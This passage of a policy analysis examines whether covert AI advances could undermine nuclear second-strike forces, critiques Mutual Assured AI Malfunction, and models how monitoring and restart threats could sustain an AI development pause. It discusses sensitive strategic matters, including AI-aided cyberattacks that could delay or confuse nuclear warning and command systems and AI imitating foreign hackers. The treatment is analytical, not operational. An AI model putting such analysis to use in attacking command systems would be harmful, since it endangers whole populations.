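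None of these countermeasures helps if the trucks are still in garrison, and Pimpale notes that Russia and China keep them there in peacetime. Either country could fix this quickly by always keeping some trucks on the move, though this would lead to more accidents.

### Missile defence

An attacker with good missile defences would not need to destroy every enemy weapon. Pimpale says the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting. If the shots are independent, six interceptors have a 99 per cent chance of stopping one warhead, so 44 are enough for about seven warheads. Pimpale imagines thousands more on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. A space-based system needs so many because most of its satellites are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment.

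Even a very good missile defence would fail against a large surviving force. A defence that stopped 99 per cent of warheads would still let through an average of about seven of the 736 in the earlier example, and would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of stopping them all. If the attacker had already sunk the submarines and only 16 warheads were left, the chance of stopping them all would rise to about 85 per cent. Missile defence is therefore dangerous mainly in combination with a way of finding submarines.

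Decoys make missile defense harder because a light balloon travels along the same path as a heavy warhead above the atmosphere. AI might learn to tell them apart, but it would need realistic data on enemy decoys, and Winter-Levy expects rivals to hide that data or corrupt it during missile tests.

Costs also favour the side launching the missiles. In an example from Pimpale, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million. For the defence to keep up, interceptors would have to become more than ten times cheaper while missiles became no cheaper. The two- or threefold saving from automating research and administration would not be enough.

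No country could put 100,000 interceptors into orbit without others noticing the launches, although it might disguise some as other satellites. Rivals would have years to add missiles and decoys, or to find ways around the defence. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean beneath any missile shield. Fearon thinks a desperate state might even smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities in advance, which might preserve its ability to retaliate.

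### Attacks on command and warning systems

Hacking needs much less visible preparation than finding submarines or building interceptors. An attacker might use AI to blind the satellites that detect missile launches, or to stop a launch order from reaching the crews. Pimpale doubts that anyone could take over a warning system outright, but thinks Anthropic's Mythos model, which is good at finding software flaws, shows how AI could help confuse or delay one.

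A short delay in ordering a launch could give an attacker enough time to destroy the silos. Pimpale estimates that missiles fired from submarines near the coast could hit inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a launch. But submarines at sea can wait, because they would not be destroyed during the delay. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the captain what to do if the government has been destroyed. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to make retaliation possible after an attack has killed the leadership.

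Nuclear states usually protect their command systems from cyberattack by keeping critical systems off outside networks and having several ways to send the same order. Winter-Levy and Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the American command system has more than 150 component systems, and that some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. An attacker would need to stay undetected inside several such networks for a long time, and could not test its malware on the real targets. If the defender found the intrusion, it might conclude that an attack was about to begin. Still, Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider cyberattacks the hardest of these threats to assess, and outsiders have little evidence for judging them.

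### Whether the defender would have time to respond

Every countermeasure takes time, and Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military capability faster than the threatened country can adapt. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike. Dispersing trucks and building decoys could take less time than that, but developing a new class of submarine would take much longer.

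*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is more pessimistic, arguing that nuclear forces only buy time and that a country without comparable AI would eventually fail to protect them. This could happen if the lead keeps growing for many years, because the leader could answer each countermeasure faster than the follower could invent another. But the follower only has to keep the leader from being confident of destroying almost all of its nuclear forces, and the nets, decoys and spare launchers that help with this do not require advanced AI.

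The hardest covert gains to respond to in time would be hacking and better analysis of data a rival already has, because neither requires building anything large and visible.

### Whether a leader would trust it

A disarming strike might be technically possible but still too uncertain for any sane leader to order. Suppose the defender has five submarines at sea and 200 launchers on the roads, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 90 per cent, it would need a 99.95 per cent chance against each target.

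Nobody could check such numbers beforehand. Fearon points out that the attack would be a single event with thousands of steps and no realistic test, so even a superintelligent system would have no good data for estimating the odds of success. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI's claim to have located all of China's nuclear weapons. Even a correct claim might not be persuasive, because the AI would also have to rule out every decoy.

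Some leaders might accept less than complete success. American planners have long sought to limit the damage their country would suffer in a nuclear war, and a president who expected war anyway might think an attack worthwhile if it meant losing two cities instead of 20. Pimpale says that accurate, low-yield weapons could reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands, which might weaken moral objections. He also thinks the leading country could get what it wanted by threatening an attack without carrying it out.

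The historical evidence is mildly reassuring. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, and it has not attacked Russia since Lieber and Press published their warning. But neither case involved a leader who believed a rival's AI would soon make his own country helpless.

### Whether the rival would fear it

A country may react to the possibility of a disarming strike long before anyone could carry one out. RAND researchers wrote in 2018 that even a modest improvement in locating missiles "might substantially undermine a state's sense of security" (reported in Government Executive, 2018). Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to use nuclear weapons in a crisis.

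The steps that protect a country's ability to retaliate can also make war more likely. A frightened government might prepare to launch as soon as its sensors reported an attack, or let junior commanders fire without orders. It might also use AI to read its warning data faster. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) recalls that in 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, which then showed a Soviet attack. An AI judging only from the sensor data would almost certainly have classified it as real.

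The Modern War Institute suggests that uncertainty could also discourage a first strike, because the attacker would not know which of its targets were real. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700, according to AI Frontiers, so governments can live with a large disadvantage if they trust that enough of their weapons would survive an attack. But a covert AI gain might weaken that trust without giving governments anything they could count, as they can count warheads. With New START no longer in force, they might add warheads to counter a threat that may not exist.

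An agreement could try to remove the fear that AI will undermine nuclear deterrents. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes using special hardware in AI chips to support guarantees that a state's AI work will not undermine other states' deterrents. Lin considers any limit on military uses of AI fundamentally unverifiable, because satellites cannot show what a computer is doing and a determined state could disguise its code. Radar satellites and interceptors would be easier to limit because other countries can observe them. Pimpale raises the possibility of such limits but doubts that a country with a clear lead would agree to them. The ABM Treaty is a partial precedent, but Washington and Moscow were roughly equal when they signed it.

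### Countries without nuclear forces

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so nuclear deterrence does not directly protect the others. Fearon expects AI to make armies more effective at taking territory from non-nuclear opponents, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He guesses that AI will favour defenders once both sides have it, but with a secret lead only one side would have it.

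Some of these countries have nuclear-armed allies, but an ally's promise is less certain than a country's own weapons. An American president might risk nuclear war to stop an invasion of Japan, but probably not to stop China from using better AI to dominate Japan's industry or influence its elections. Taiwan has no formal American promise to defend it. A covert AI gain that the United States could safely ignore might therefore seriously endanger Taiwan. A treaty between the nuclear powers that tolerated such gains would leave much of the risk to other countries.

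## Threats to disable a rival's AI project as a form of retaliation

A government that fears a rival's AI could threaten to disable the AI project instead of threatening the rival's cities. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two rivals both have assured retaliation.

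"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a country about to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, would threaten its rivals' survival, because it could use the system to dominate them or lose control of it, in which case the system might destroy everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would not try to race ahead. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) notes in its review of the debate that the argument is both a prediction about how states will behave and advice on making the resulting standoff more stable.

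The attacks would escalate in steps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, lists them in its critique *Refining MAIM* (2025): covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The early steps would give the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want governments to tell one another which projects they would attack, to build data centres away from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people, and to accept inspections.

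### The parallel with nuclear retaliation

Nuclear deterrence and the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project both depend on mutual vulnerability. Each side leaves something valuable open to attack by the other, and neither tries to gain supremacy because the response would be too damaging. But nuclear retaliation follows an attack, while sabotage has to happen before the rival's project succeeds.

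| | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage under MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A nuclear attack | Evidence of a dangerous AI project |
| What a government must know to carry it out | Who attacked, and where that country's cities are | Where the project is, and how close it is to success |
| When it has to happen | Any time after the attack | Before the rival gains a decisive advantage |
| Effect of a violation that nobody finds | Retaliation is still possible | There is no sabotage |

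In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, such as an unmistakable trigger and a response that is almost certain to succeed. They think MAIM lacks four of these and that the other three are doubtful.

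Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. MAIM, they say, is preemption, like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and they drew the nuclear parallel only to explain the idea. That is a fair answer to complaints about the name, but it also means that MAIM cannot protect against a covert AI gain the way submarines protected against hidden warheads. The United States could have retaliated against a Soviet attack that used a hundred secret warheads without having known about them, whereas a government has to know that an AI project exists before it can sabotage it.

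A late response might still work against a small gain. If the gain did not protect its owner's data centres, rivals could discover it when the owner used it, and attack the data centres then. But they might not recognize it, because advanced AI could imitate another country's hackers, which Wildeford and Delaney note could lead the victim of a cyberattack to blame the wrong government. The owner could also have copied the finished model to other sites. A late response would probably fail against a decisive gain because, as Mazarr points out, a country that had already reached superintelligence could prevent the attack.

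### How much a threat loses when it depends on detection

Tan's model of the AI race illustrates the difference. In the earlier example, the prize had to be worth more than 2 to make racing worthwhile, but more than 102 to justify a nuclear first strike if retaliation caused a loss of 100. Suppose rivals have a 30 per cent chance of finding a secret AI project and an 80 per cent chance of stopping one they find. They would then stop 24 per cent of secret projects, which raises the prize needed to make racing worthwhile only from 2 to about 2.6. They would have to stop about 98 per cent to raise it to 102.

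The threat is weak partly because a cheater has little to lose by defying it. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr observed in an early RAND critique that a country loses its AI programme whether it obeys the threat or defies it and is attacked.

Rivals could threaten something worse than disabling the project. In the same example, if the prize is worth 102 and rivals still have a 30 per cent chance of finding the project, the cheater would have to lose about 126 from the extra punishment, more than the 100 it would lose from nuclear retaliation. MIRI similarly argues, without numbers, that rivals using MAIM would probably have to threaten much more than the project itself, which would make them far more likely to start an uncontrolled conflict.

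Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests that governments agree publicly, in advance, that anyone who gains from breaking an AI agreement will face a punishment greater than the gain. This would not depend on finding the project in time. But a country with a decisive advantage may be beyond punishment. Manheim answers that the agreement would also show any future superintelligence how to remedy the violation that created it. This is optimistic, because it relies on the cheater's own AI to enforce the agreement against the cheater.

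### Finding the project

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments would miss dangerous projects and attack harmless ones. They can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms, which they cannot see from outside. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them, although DeepSeek was a known company that published its work. If China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, Washington might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence.

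False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is making a secret bid. Suppose also that intelligence agencies would notice 80 per cent of real bids, and would wrongly report one 10 per cent of the time when there was none. Only about 30 per cent of their warnings would be correct, so a president who attacked after every warning would usually attack a country that had not cheated.

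Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI companies, and that security at most of these companies is lax. They expect inspections to supplement the spying later. Their reply is reasonable for today's leading companies. But a government hiding a project from a treaty partner would presumably guard it much better than a company guards a product it plans to sell, and might spread false reports that its research was going badly.

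Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought the threat of sabotage would give governments leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a government that needs inspections to find a project cannot credibly threaten to sabotage it before inspectors have found it. The government could threaten other targets until the rival let inspectors in, but MIRI knows of no precedent for that, and the rival would have good reason to resist blackmail.

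### Deciding when to attack

Even a government with good intelligence would have to decide how much AI progress by a rival to tolerate. Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a country advances in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks has proposed a red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people.

MIRI objects that this leaves almost no margin for error, because a country could go from permitted software development to a decisive advantage very quickly. Drawing the line earlier would be hard, since a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually also better at AI research. Developers can also add abilities to a model after training it, in ways they did not foresee.

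A project can approach such a line gradually. According to Anthropic's figures for 2026, the AI-led share of its research work rose from 1 to 26 per cent. It is hard to say at what point in that rise a rival should have attacked, and a secret project would not publish such figures.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that most projections give rivals months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has taken down the American power grid. If all else fails, a state can use a small act of sabotage to warn its rival that it has gone too far. IAPS adds that Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, yet this uncertainty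 still restrains it.

Vague threats can deter, but Russian pilots know that NATO can see them, whereas rivals may not detect a hidden AI project. The government running it would then hear no complaints and suffer no small attacks, and might conclude that it could safely continue.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Hendrycks and Khoja think current AI projects are easy to disrupt. The most advanced ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Protecting all this would take much time and effort and make a developer less competitive.

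MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project but not end it. Developers watch training closely and can go back to a saved version of a model if something goes wrong. The Stuxnet worm, which physically damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In MIRI's experience of war games about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and both sides continued more slowly. Neither cyberattacks nor missile strikes stopped AI development in any of the games MIRI's author had seen, though there were few of them and war games are weak evidence.

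A delay is useful only if somebody uses the time, for example to restart a programme or to negotiate. Oscar Delaney's review for IAPS counts MAIM as working if it delays AI development by at least six months, and gives that about a 25 per cent chance. This figure combines three guesses, which take the United States as the leader: a 70 per cent chance that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China then attacks effectively, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States then backs down. The guesses assume that Chinese spies could follow the American effort fairly well, so the chance of stopping a well-hidden project would be lower.

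MAIM also requires countries to leave their AI exposed. IAPS notes that an American government that wanted MAIM to work should avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that China could see what American companies were doing and would have less need for missiles. Weak security would also let China steal the models. One commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, who defended MAIM, welcomed such theft as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. American officials would find that hard to accept, especially if terrorists could steal the models too.

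Later proposals from RAND would instead protect AI projects from attack. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and to disperse and protect their data centres in case the promises fail. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want AI infrastructure that can withstand attack, and say they were inspired by what stabilized the Cold War. Such infrastructure would make AI more like nuclear forces that can survive a first strike, but it would also protect a cheater's data centres from sabotage.

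### Attacks between nuclear powers

A country may hesitate to attack a nuclear-armed rival's data centres even if it knows where they are. In 2018 the United States declared that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The country leading in AI could strengthen this fear by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If better security ruled out cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only option left, and *Against racing to AGI* considers that situation dangerously unstable.

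The early RAND critique predicted a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's research almost to the point of paranoia. A government that thought its own project was about to be attacked might attack first. Rendall and colleagues point out another danger, which is that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that covert cyberattacks had already compromised its systems, so both sides could expect to win.

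Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on the race to superintelligence, not on MAIM. They argue that without agreed rules, frightened governments would attack sooner and on worse evidence, and a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war. They are partly right, because governments would fear a rival's superintelligence even if no one had published a doctrine. But publicly threatening to destroy AI projects gives governments a reason to hide them, and secrecy makes mistaken attacks more likely.

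The United States could try to make preventive attacks less tempting by reassuring its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint (2026)* proposes diplomatic, technical and institutional ways to do this, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow. Such measures might reassure rivals a little, but only if the AI project is declared.

Waiting is also far more dangerous for a country that relies on sabotage than it was for the United States in the 9M729 dispute, because under MAIM a government that spent too long checking its evidence could lose its only remedy.

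### Large, visible projects

Threats of sabotage are most likely to deter a project too large to hide. MIRI therefore wants red lines much earlier than Hendrycks does, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Monitors could see a violation while there was still time to act, and governments would not have to judge how capable a foreign model was. These limits would also mean giving up or postponing many useful AI systems. In 2023, MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested a similar international ban on advanced AI development, whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it.

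A threat to disable a rival's AI project could help enforce a treaty that tolerates small violations. In Harold Brown's double bind, this threat is one reason a large violation would fail once monitors detected it. But the threat could not make an undetected project harmless. How much cheating a treaty could tolerate would therefore depend on how well monitors could find secret projects and how much damage the projects they missed could do.

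The threat might still help with hidden projects by forcing cheaters to keep them small, which would give rivals more time to find them. Suppose a project with 100,000 chips would gain a decisive advantage in nine months, but rivals would certainly find and destroy it. A cheater might hide 20,000 chips instead. If a project with a fifth of the chips takes five times as long, the smaller one would need 45 months. Rivals that needed six months to respond would then have 39 months to find it, instead of three for the larger project. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, and the larger project still took nine months, the smaller one would take only about 22 months, and rivals would have to find it within the first 16.

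## Restarting development in time as the answer to a secret advance

A country that had paused its AI work under an agreement could respond to another party's secret advance by resuming that work. If it caught up before the cheater's lead mattered, the cheater would gain little, and no country would need to bomb a data centre. Rival navies relied on a similar ability to catch up when battleships took years to build.

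The closest nuclear parallel to restarting AI development is the American plan to load spare warheads onto missiles if Russia exceeded the New START limits. Both responses match the cheater's gain instead of punishing it. In its 1990 study of START, OTA listed three hedges that the treaty would allow: continued weapons research, factories able to build more than the limits permitted, and mobile missiles, which would make cheating less rewarding because they could survive an attack. A paused AI developer could keep its researchers and chips, which correspond to the first two hedges. It would have no equivalent of the mobile missiles, or of the submarines that could retaliate while the United States loaded its spare warheads, so it would have to restart quickly enough to do without them.

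### A model of a paused race

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan calculates how quickly development would have to restart. He built a model to test plans such as AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035 once AI matches top human experts, and resume it in 2040.

In the model, both countries stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. One country is six months ahead. If the follower secretly resumed work while the leader stayed paused, it would need 12 months to catch up rather than six, because 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from absorbing the leader's ideas, and fewer of these remain as the gap closes.

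Gan gives each country the same payoffs:

- 2.5 if both countries pause
- 3.2 if it advances secretly and its rival never responds
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances

Without monitoring, a country gets a higher payoff by advancing whatever its rival does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. Both countries therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both paused.

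Monitoring can change this. Let *m* be the average number of times per month that monitors would detect a secret project, and *w* the response window in months. The chance that they find nothing in time is e^(−mw). The cheater then gets 3.2. If they do find the project, the other country restarts and the cheater gets only the 1.0 from a race. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw))

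This means e^(−*mw*) can be at most 1.5/2.2, so *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, which Gan calls the breakout temptation. The monitoring intensity *m* must therefore be at least 0.383 divided by the response window *w*.

With a 12-month window, that is about 0.032 detections a month, or one every 31 months on average. Monitors would have only a 32 per cent chance of finding a secret project in time, so 68 per cent of attempted breakouts would succeed. The risk of being caught is still enough to deter cheating in the model, because a cheater loses 1.5 compared with complying if it is caught and gains only 0.7 if it escapes.

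That is a much weaker standard than Nitze's definition of effective verification. Setting it requires knowing how much the rival's leaders value an unanswered lead. If they valued it at 5 instead of 3.2, monitors would need a 62.5 per cent chance of timely detection to deter them.

More monitoring would help, but monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times *m*. A pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country would accept more than about 0.056 detections a month. Even at that level, a breakout at the start of the pause would have a 51 per cent chance of success. Reducing that chance to 10 per cent would lower each country's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause.

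A timely restart also leaves the honest country with 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it expected. The threat to restart may discourage cheating, but it does not make cheating harmless the way submarines made a hundred hidden warheads harmless.

### Why the response window shrinks

The pause stops research on better AI, but both countries can still add chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause can therefore do research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day, so it catches up faster.

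| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Detections needed per month | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The agreement fails after month 18.9, when catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would leave both countries worse off than the 1.0 they would get from racing. The leader's AI is still as far ahead as on the first day, so officials who watched only the capability gap would miss the danger. The pause in *AI 2040* lasts five years, more than three times as long as this agreement holds.

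A fixed deadline for detection would fail too. Detecting cheating within ten months is soon enough if the follower starts on the first day of the pause, but a follower that started a year into the pause would already have overtaken the leader by then.

If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause, after which the follower could not catch up before the scheduled restart. At twice the cost, neither country would sign. The countries could also agree to do equal amounts of safety research, which would make the pause safer and so more valuable to both. In Gan's example, this extends the agreement to month 25.5.

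### Rivals that are closer together

In the main example, the follower's independent research is equivalent to what the leader could do with only 1.7 per cent of its own computing power. That figure is probably much too low for China, which has large AI companies and its own chip makers.

A follower that was still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months without absorbing any of the leader's ideas. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and the countries would not reach an agreement at the original cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, they could at least begin a pause.

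If both countries had equally capable AI, a secret advance would put the cheater ahead at once. Whether an agreement could work would then depend on how long a lead has to be before it is decisive. If six months is enough, no agreement works at the original monitoring cost, but if it takes 12 months of full-speed progress, an agreement can last until month 12.4. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, which is close to the lag in Gan's main example. But the results for a stronger follower show that how long a pause can last does not depend only on the length of the lead.

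### What the dates depend on

Gan describes the inputs as illustrative, and the dates are not forecasts. He chose the payoffs and monitoring costs without evidence for them. In the model, there are no false alarms, a cheater cannot stop once it has begun, and any restart within the response window fully restores the race. The follower always has 12 months to answer a secret advance by the leader. If that time also shrank as computing power grew, the agreement could end at month 12.4.

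The most doubtful assumption is that being overtaken means losing. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day and overtakes a leader that waits out the full 36 months. The leader then restarts and, at month 39.6, still becomes the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If all that matters is who finishes first, this violation was harmless even though nobody answered it. The shrinking window matters if a country can use a temporary lead, for example to break into its rival's computer networks.

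False alarms would do less harm here than they would if the response were sabotage. A government that restarted its own research by mistake would not have attacked anyone, and both countries could pause again. Frequent mistakes would still ruin the agreement.

The model considers only all-out breakouts, but its formula for catch-up time also gives a rough idea of how much harm a small covert gain would do. In the simplest version, with research at a constant speed, the follower catches up in

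ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months

where *G* is the gap in capability, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by absorbing the leader's ideas. Take a follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. If it secretly closed half the gap and then stopped, it would still need about eight months to close the rest. That is longer than the 6.9 months an agreement needs, so the leader could tolerate the gain at the start of a pause. A year later, with the follower's own research twice as fast, the same gain would leave only about five months.

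### Whether a paused country could restart quickly

A country that had paused AI development would probably not need new data centres to restart it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing AI by having companies use more of their chips to serve customers and fewer for research. In its example, research on new capabilities falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's computing power, and 51 per cent goes to serving customers. To restart, the company would switch chips back to research, which would make its service worse. The chips serving customers are AI's closest equivalent to warheads in storage, and they have the same drawback, because a cheater could use its own for a breakout.

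Political decisions might take longer than moving the chips. The dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile, for example, lasted eleven years. In Gan's main example, the agreement ends at month 14.8 instead of 18.9 if there is a one-month delay between detection and restart, and at month 10.9 if the delay is two months.

Treaty law could cause such a delay. According to Finke, START required six months' notice of withdrawal and New START required three. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement. If a country had to wait out its notice before restarting, Gan's figures imply that a three-month notice period would end the agreement after about seven months, and a four-month period would end it after about four months. Six months' notice would rule out an agreement from the start. Finke intended the notice period for a different emergency, in which a country outside the agreement starts building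 a large data centre. An agreement that relied on a timely restart would need a separate clause letting a country resume work as soon as monitors confirmed a violation.

### Whether it would want to restart

The threat of a restart deters cheating only if the leader would rather race than wait once it discovers that the follower has cheated. With Gan's payoffs it would, since racing is worth 1.0 to the leader and waiting 0.6. But these figures assume a 40 per cent chance that a race ends in an AI catastrophe. If that chance were 54 per cent and nothing else changed, racing would be worth slightly less than waiting, and the follower could cheat without fearing a restart.

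In Gan's simulation of the scenario itself, the risk is much higher, with an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe if the countries race from the start. At that risk, the leader would rather wait than restart development, so no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough to make the leader's threat to restart credible. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement works only from then until month 10.4.

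The danger of a race is the main reason to pause, but it also makes the threat to resume the race less believable. Nitze similarly doubted whether an American president would dare to retaliate. A threat to load spare warheads is much more believable, because loading them does not itself risk destroying the country that does it.

A government that saw little danger in racing would restart development readily, but it would have less reason to pause or to pay for monitoring. When Gan lowers the simulated risk of a race to 28 per cent, the agreement lasts almost no time at the original monitoring cost and only about five months at half the cost.

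### What better algorithms do to the window

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had overestimated how much computing power the company used, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some of the most capable in the world. McCandlish said that many recent gains had come from better algorithms, and that progress might speed up further as AI took over more of the research, even if training runs did not grow much. Anthropic now wants regulation to start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold it previously supported.

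Algorithmic progress could shorten the response window even if neither country bought another chip. Gan finds that if computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would end at month 10.9. Tripling algorithmic efficiency each year, on top of the growth in chips he assumes, would have nearly the same effect.

Progress may be faster than that for developers who are catching up. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed to match an existing level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. At the lower rate, a system that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 6 × 10²⁴ in a year, which is below even Anthropic's proposed threshold. But these figures come from years when companies were racing and publishing some of their methods, and a pause on research should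 slow progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that better algorithms have helped large developers more than small ones, so a small hidden project might gain much less than the average.

*AI 2040* may be particularly vulnerable because it would make all AI research public. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) argues that publication was supposed to be safe because monitors would watch every computing cluster large enough to use the published methods. If the best models need less computing power than the plan assumed, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough. Another user concluded that the pause could not last as long as planned. A third, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covered only most of its models and that the strongest might have used more computing power. He thought the effect on such agreements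 would depend on how much computing power the more dangerous capabilities required.

How much a developer can achieve with few chips also depends on whether the need to run experiments slows research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, although Anthropic had METR leave out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) reports that METR attributed 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration to AI, but argues that the share falls below half after counting the extra computing power that Anthropic would have had reason to give its researchers.

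Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. A hidden project with as much labour as a leading company but a tenth of the computing power for experiments would advance about 35 per cent as fast. If AI did the labour and the project had only a tenth as much labour too, it would advance a tenth as fast. Limits on chips would therefore slow a cheater considerably, even if they could not stop it.

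Governments could limit the capability of AI models instead of limiting the computing power used to train them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Companies would not cross each limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but notes that this one leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could therefore improve its model without changing the measurement. Inspectors would also be unable to test a model they did not know existed.

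### Warning each other without pausing

Daley's agreement to declare large training runs in advance is weaker than a pause. Both countries would keep developing AI, so neither would have to restart. A country that learned of a rival's large run could move more chips to research or speed up its own next model.

Daley writes that both countries would have to see any small lead as temporary, expect development to continue, and believe that the harm from rushing to catch up after a surprise would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. These conditions are easier to meet than those for a pause, because neither country has to give up progress. But the bargain achieves less, since both countries remain in the race and get no extra time for safety research. In Gan's terms, each would be closer to 1.0 than to 2.5, with fewer unpleasant surprises.

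Better algorithms would weaken this bargain too. Daley notes that a training run below the agreed threshold might produce a system the threshold was meant to catch. Developers can also give a model new abilities by letting it reason for longer when it answers, with no new training run to declare. He therefore treats large training runs as a useful warning sign for now, and expects that monitors will have to watch for other things as the technology changes.

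### When a pause should end

Setting an end date for a pause can protect the leader even if monitors find nothing. In Gan's main example, the follower initially needs 12 months to catch up, so a shorter pause would end before the follower caught up. A short pause would not protect the follower, because the leader could secretly use that time to extend its lead.

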